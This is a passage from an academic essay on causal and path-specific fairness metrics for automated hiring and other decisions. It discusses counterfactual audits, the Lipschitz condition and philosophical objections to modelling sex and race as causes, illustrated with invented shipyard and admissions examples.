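Organizations that have to audit decisions today cannot wait for agreement on a causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only query access to the system that scores candidates. The audit divides the inputs into merit features, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies. It then sets the protected inputs to the values of a privileged group, leaves the merit features unchanged, and scores the candidate again. It flags a decision if the new score would reverse it.

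Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained a classifier on the Adult census data as a substitute. The audit flagged 8.0% of the classifier's decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have become acceptances. One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The size of the change in score identified flagged decisions much better than group membership did. But the flags are based on that same change, so this result does not show that the audit finds the people whom discrimination harmed.

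The audit measures how much a scoring system relies on the inputs someone has listed as protected. Barach describes it as "Model based, not causal". It holds a candidate's education fixed even if sex or race affected it, the same shortcut as comparing P with R. In the admissions example, a university that ignores A and admits everyone with a score above 65 would pass, even though it rejects Q. If it admitted everyone for whom X + 10A exceeds 65, the audit would flag Q's admission, because setting A to 0 lowers Q's total from 70 to 60.

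When Barach reversed every flagged decision on the Adult dataset, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% to 45% of the men's rate, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a benchmark. Barach attributes the remaining gap to the correlation between the merit features and the protected attributes. A causal model is needed to determine whether that correlation is itself an effect of sex or race.

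Boonen and colleagues also needed a substitute for the counterfactual. They used two datasets, with 100,000 and 17,001 policies, and treated gender as the protected attribute. They sorted customers into small groups using a causal forest, which repeatedly splits people by their recorded characteristics. Within each group, they subtracted the men's average premium from the women's, then took the median of these differences as their measure of counterfactual unfairness.

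This measure compares real men and women with similar records, so it holds constant any characteristic that gender may have influenced. If gender affects which car people drive, a woman's twin might have a different car, but the measure compares her with men whose cars are like hers. The median can also hide large differences in opposite directions, so Boonen and colleagues also examine the full distribution of differences.

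Boonen and colleagues prefer a method that adjusts the claims used for training. A neural network brought the median difference closer to zero, but the best version of the preferred method clustered the differences more tightly around zero. For each customer, the preferred method estimates what the claims would have been with the other gender, using a weighted average of claims from similar customers of that gender. It then trains the pricing model on the average of the real and estimated claims. This technique, synthetic control, normally estimates the effect of an event, such as a new law, and researchers can check the weights against data from before the event. Boonen and colleagues point out that gender has no such earlier period, so the estimates depend on the assumption that the model captures how risk differs between men and women.

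## Which effects of a protected attribute should count

Even if a decision maker knew the true causal model and could identify everyone's counterfactual twins, two objections to causal metrics would remain. First, a causal metric ignores every difference that the protected attribute causes, and some of those differences may be relevant to the decision. Second, it assumes that we can change a person's race or sex in the model without changing anything else about the person or society, and some scholars reject this assumption.

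### When the attribute affects a skill the job needs

In this invented example, a shipyard hires welders. Schools steered girls away from workshop classes, so each woman welds ten points less well than she would have if she had been a man. The shipyard also asks each applicant's last supervisor for a rating, and supervisors mark women down by five points. With A = 1 for women,

S = U_S − 10A and R = S + U_R − 5A.

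S is welding skill, which the shipyard's test measures accurately, and R is the rating. U_S is aptitude, and U_R is anything else that affects the rating, such as punctuality.

| Applicant | Sex (A) | Skill (S) | Rating (R) | U_S | U_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Maria | 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| Lena | 1 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 5 |

If Tom had been a woman, his record would have been the same as Maria's. The basic causal metric compares people only by U_S and U_R, so it puts Tom and Maria at distance zero and requires the shipyard to give them the same chance of a job. It also puts Lena ten points from Tom, although they weld equally well.

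The shipyard could reasonably object that Tom is a better welder than Maria. The equation for skill has the same form as X = U − 10A in the admissions example, where the test understated how well prepared some applicants were. The shipyard's test is accurate, though, and the ten points are a real difference in ability. The equations don't distinguish a biased measurement from a real loss of skill, so the causal metric removes both.

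One could still defend the metric by arguing that Maria lost her ten points unfairly and that the shipyard could hire her and teach her what her school did not. This argument is more convincing if the training takes a week than if it takes three years, and less convincing if a bad weld could sink a ship. The causal model includes neither the length of the training nor the consequences of a bad weld.

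Ignoring every effect of the attribute can even protect discrimination. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim describe a start-up where salaries depend on performance and women perform one unit better than they would as men. But a biased executive adds one unit to every man's salary. If a woman had been a man, she would have performed one unit worse but received the extra unit, so she would have earned the same on average. The salaries are therefore counterfactually fair despite the bias.

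A causal metric would require the executive's bonus. If the company paid people for performance alone, women would earn one unit more than their male twins, which would violate the Lipschitz condition because the twins are at distance zero.

### Permitting some paths and forbidding others

A common response is to decide separately about each path, or chain of causes, leading from the protected attribute to the decision. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths. They imagine a construction agency where an applicant's sex can affect hiring in three ways: directly, through the number of children the applicant has, and through a test of physical strength. They would forbid the first two and permit the third. They would not consider a fitness test appropriate for an accounting job, so the same path could be discriminatory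 there.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) writes the effect along a set of unfair paths ρ as

E[Y(1, 0; ρ) − Y(0)].

Y(1, 0; ρ) is the decision when variables respond to A = 1 along the unfair paths and to A = 0 along all others. Y(0) is the decision when all variables respond to A = 0. Suppose the shipyard hires people with probability R/100. Being a woman then lowers an applicant's chance by 0.15, with 0.10 coming through skill and 0.05 from the supervisors' penalty. If only the penalty is unfair, hiring with probability (R + 5A)/100 removes the unfair part.

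This formula gives an average, so harm to some people can cancel benefits to others. A stricter version applies to individuals. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) cites Silvia Chiappa's *Path-specific counterfactual fairness*, which requires the decision about a person to match the one they would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness when every path is unfair.

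The same idea can change a causal metric. To find Tom's twin when only the supervisors' penalty is unfair:

1. Infer U_S = 70 and U_R = 5 from his record, as before.
2. Set A to 1 in the equation for the rating, but leave it at 0 in the equation for skill.
3. Recompute the record. His skill stays at 70, and his rating becomes 70 + 5 − 5 = 70.

These are Lena's skill and rating, so Tom's equal is now Lena, not Maria. The new distance compares people by S and U_R instead of the basic causal metric's U_S and U_R. If the shipyard also permitted the supervisors' penalty, it would compare people by S and R − S, the part of the rating that skill does not explain. Each distance in the table is the sum of the two differences.

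| Pair | No path permitted | Path through skill permitted | Both paths permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Maria | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Tom and Lena | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Maria and Lena | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The distance between the two women is the same whichever paths are permitted, so in this model the choice of paths affects only the distances between women and men. Those distances limit how much the two groups' hiring rates can differ. If aptitude has the same distribution in both groups, forbidding every path forces equal hiring rates. With the distances divided by 100, permitting the path through skill allows the rates to differ by up to 0.10.

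A cruder alternative is to leave out every variable on an unfair path. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) warns that, when there are several unfair paths, this requires removing every feature the attribute affects and may seriously reduce accuracy. The shipyard would have to discard both the test and the rating.

Nabi and Shpitser tested their approach on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. For illustration, they assumed that predictions may use prior convictions even if race influenced them, and they forbade only the direct effect of race. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black while keeping prior convictions the same multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model instead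 lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

The result depends on accepting the path through convictions. If heavier policing of black neighbourhoods produced some of the convictions, that path is questionable too, and a model that meets the constraint could still pass on the effects of that policing.

### What to assume about paths nobody has judged

Judging every path separately is tedious, so *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) labels variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept; the paper's example is department choice in the Berkeley admissions data. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences but that should not affect the decision, such as a person's name.

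The two labels go with opposite defaults. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while on the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose the shipyard labels skill as resolving and says nothing about ratings. A skeptic would forbid the supervisors' penalty, but someone with the benevolent viewpoint would permit it until the rating was labelled a proxy.

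Deleting a proxy may not remove its influence, because the proxy can also affect other features. A predictor then needs the proxy as an input to subtract its effect, much as the insurer in the red-car example needed to know drivers' race.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that an auditor cannot in general tell from statistics about the attribute, features, outcomes and predictions whether an unacceptable path remains, even when the resolving variables are labelled. The auditor needs the causal graph too.

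### What the Lipschitz condition implies about causes

Plečko and Bareinboim ask which of these effects the original Lipschitz condition controls. They divide all variables except the attribute and the decision into mediators and confounders. Mediators, such as a test result, lie on a path from the attribute to the decision. Confounders, such as age, may share hidden causes with the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim also assume that no hidden factor links the decision to any other variable.

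Under these assumptions, the Lipschitz condition rules out a direct effect if the metric ignores the protected attribute. Companies A and B from the earlier example violated the assumptions.

Even under the assumptions, the condition can hide effects that are not direct. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a firm hires accountants using only a test, and the metric is the difference in test scores. Women score one unit higher than men of the same age. Older candidates score higher, but female candidates are younger on average because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two differences cancel, so men and women have the same distribution of scores.

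The firm satisfies the Lipschitz condition up to a constant factor and hires both groups at the same rate. But sex affects hiring by 14 percentage points through test performance, and the association between sex and age cancels this effect. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the cancellation may be acceptable if women choose to move to other professions, but could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions drive them out, although the data would be the same in both cases.

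A causal metric would not help these women. It would put each woman at distance zero from a man of her age who scored one unit lower. If a firm corrected its test scores to match, it would remove the advantage women have over men of the same age but keep the disadvantage they have from being younger. It would therefore hire fewer women than men.

The firm could instead use a metric that counts differences in every mediator and confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under this metric, the earthmover distance between the groups is zero only if sex is independent of all these variables. This condition conflicts with the American legal doctrine of business necessity, which can allow an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages one group if it is relevant to the job. For example, the shipyard could not bring the distance between men and women to zero while its metric counted skill.

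This last result is a problem only for institutions that also want the groups to be at distance zero. The Lipschitz condition alone would let the shipyard hire men and women at different rates. A metric based on recorded features does not distinguish a gap in skill from a gap caused by biased ratings, so the condition would allow different rates in either case.

### Selective counterfactual consistency

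Software can enforce a choice of paths once someone has made it. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, consider several institutions that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. The institutions train a model together without sharing their raw data. Their policy must assign each feature to one of three groups:

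- features that the protected attribute does not affect
- mediators, which the policy permits to change with the attribute
- impermissible proxies

For each person, the system generates an altered record for another value of the protected attribute. It changes the permitted mediators and keeps the unaffected features and the proxies fixed. Training also discourages the system from revealing the attribute through the proxies. A penalty then reduces the difference between the model's predictions for the original and altered records. Wasif and colleagues call this selective counterfactual consistency.

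They compared it with four other methods, using the flip rate, which is the share of people whose predicted class changes when the system alters their record. These are the averages over 30 runs when the data had a similar distribution across institutions:

| Data | Protected attribute | Lowest flip rate among the other methods | Flip rate of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | 0.68% | 0.09% |
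| Heart disease | Sex | 9.13% | 2.11% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | Race | 0.55% | 0.02% |

The new method had the highest accuracy on the heart data. It was 1.3 percentage points below the most accurate method on the credit data and 0.1 below on COMPAS.

Despite its name, the method is quite different from path-specific fairness. It lets a permitted mediator change in the altered record but penalizes the model if that change affects the prediction. If the shipyard labelled skill a permitted mediator, the system might lower Tom's skill from 70 to 60 in the altered record and then penalize the model for predicting a worse result. Path-specific fairness would allow that difference. Wasif and colleagues say they want decisions to be stable under small, plausible changes to mediators, and they do not claim to remove all effects through them.

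They also say that their contribution is to enforce a declared policy, not to decide it. In the experiments, however, the system used a statistical ranking to label features. It labelled the 60% most closely associated with the protected attribute as mediators, and then labelled half of these as proxies. A ranking like this can find features that deserve scrutiny, but it cannot determine whether a lender may fairly use them. The low flip rates therefore show that predictions were stable under the generated changes, but not whether anyone would endorse the policy.

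### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Path-specific fairness assumes that sex and its effects are separate things, so that one can change some links between them and keep the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex is. Their argument also applies to race and has five steps:

1. Structural causal models are modular, which means that one can change any mechanism in the model without altering the others.
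2. A model that includes sex as a cause therefore treats it as a trait that exists apart from its supposed effects, and that would mean the same thing if those effects changed.
3. Many of these supposed effects are in fact part of what makes sex the social category it is.
4. Changing them therefore changes the category itself, just as removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that is no longer water.
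5. A counterfactual that changes sex and its effects separately therefore need not tell us whether a decision discriminates in the society we live in.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain using religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what Catholicism is, even though one could draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes them. A modular model would imply that if all Catholics attended Saturday services at a synagogue instead, Catholicism would be otherwise unchanged.

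Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on people's earlobes. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and employers treated them as unsuited to it, rejecting them would start to resemble discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination is wrong in its particular way because of the social practices that causal models represent as separate effects of sex.

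A causal analyst of the Berkeley admissions data might ask how the university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics would then no longer be a male field, so applying to it as a woman would mean something different. The answer to the analyst's question would not necessarily show whether Berkeley discriminated when mathematics was a male field.

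The argument is strongest against counterfactuals that change a whole society. A causal metric involves changing only one person. Tom's twin is a woman who grew up in the existing society, where schools still steer girls away from workshop classes, and one more woman would not change what being a woman means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine changing one feature of one person, such as a Catholic who no longer attends Mass, but they answer that we study individual cases only to learn about general relations between categories. That answer is less convincing for individual fairness, which concerns how one applicant is treated.

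But the argument still complicates the choice of which paths to permit. To permit the effect of sex on skill and forbid its effect on ratings, the shipyard must treat them as separate mechanisms. If supervisors underrate women partly because few women weld, the two are not separate, because changing who learns to weld would also change the penalty in women's ratings.

### Replies to the objection

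Kusner and colleagues reply that a variable such as race is a single number that summarises complex events. Changing it in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, such as a different name, neighbourhood or school. Each might be possible separately, even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because plausible causal chains from race to a decision justify the claim that the decision is unfair.

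This makes the counterfactual easier to understand but also shows that it is incomplete until someone says which changes the shorthand includes and when they happen. If Tom had become a woman on the day he applied, only the sex on his form would be different, whereas if he had been born a girl, his schooling would be different too. In the shipyard example, the first change leaves his skill at 70 and the second lowers it to 60, so choosing between them is close to choosing which paths to count.

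*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the assumption of modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals. These keep the causal laws fixed and trace a different race or sex back to differences in earlier circumstances. This creates a difficulty for causal metrics because those earlier circumstances are background variables. To identify a person's twin, Ehyaei and colleagues hold every background variable fixed except the protected attribute's own. Using backtracking counterfactuals in their construction would therefore require a different definition of who counts as the same person.

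### Changing only what an evaluator perceives

Some experiments avoid the problem by changing what an evaluator believes about a person. Kusner and colleagues interpret randomizing the names on job applications as an intervention on perceived race, which is one aspect of race. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise recommend intervening on proxies such as names, because experimenters can replace a name but can't assign race or gender at random.

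Leininger and colleagues' study of résumés written by language models was an experiment of this kind. Each job profile appeared with every name, so the differences between the résumés for male and female names came from the name, not from qualifications.

The experiment varied a candidate's perceived gender and origin, but not the education or work history the candidate might have had as a member of another group. It also measured the wording of résumés rather than who would get a job, so it does not show how much the differences would matter to an employer.

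Tan and colleagues' study of hiring judgments changed candidates' languages, activities and hobbies instead of their names. Some of these changes may alter more than the perceived protected attribute. An employer might value a second language for its own sake, so a model that prefers a candidate who speaks one could be responding partly to the skill and not to ethnicity.

Nabi and Shpitser treat name-swapping experiments as tests of a direct effect, because the name changes while the qualifications stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of these studies repeat the mistake they criticize, since a name affects an evaluator only through what society associates with it. Their objection challenges the idea that the experiment isolates race itself, but not the finding that the evaluator treated the two names differently.

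Such experiments cannot produce the twins needed for a causal metric that forbids every path. In the admissions example, changing only the name on P's file is equivalent to the shortcut of comparing P with R.

### How much of the moral choice remains

Dwork and colleagues left it to society to decide which differences between people are relevant, and Fleisher objected that this requires moral judgments before the metric exists. Causal metrics turn much of this decision into a choice of which causal paths to permit. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis by Niki Kilbertus, centres its approach on "deliberate judgment calls about the fairness of causal influences". Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure for detecting discrimination also requires the user to specify in advance which variables fall under business necessity.

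The new question is easier to discuss. People can give reasons for and against letting a shipyard count a skill that women had less chance to learn, but it is harder to argue about whether the distance between Tom and Maria should be 0.10 or 0.15. The new question also has fewer possible answers. The shipyard has two paths to accept or reject, which gives four combinations, and ten independent judgments of this kind would give 1,024. Without a causal model, a similarity metric could assign any distance to each pair of people, within the limits of the triangle inequality.

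In the shipyard example, the decision about a single path determines whether Tom's equal is Maria or Lena, and whether men and women must be hired at the same rate. The weights and scale of the distance also have to be chosen.

The right answer may also depend on details that the causal graph leaves out. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of sex on department choice at Berkeley if the choice was under the applicants' control. Suppose women lost six of the ten points of skill because schools barred girls from workshop classes, and the other four because girls preferred other subjects. A shipyard that accepts the effects of free choice would add back six points and leave Maria four points from Tom. Someone who thinks upbringing shaped those preferences would add back all ten.
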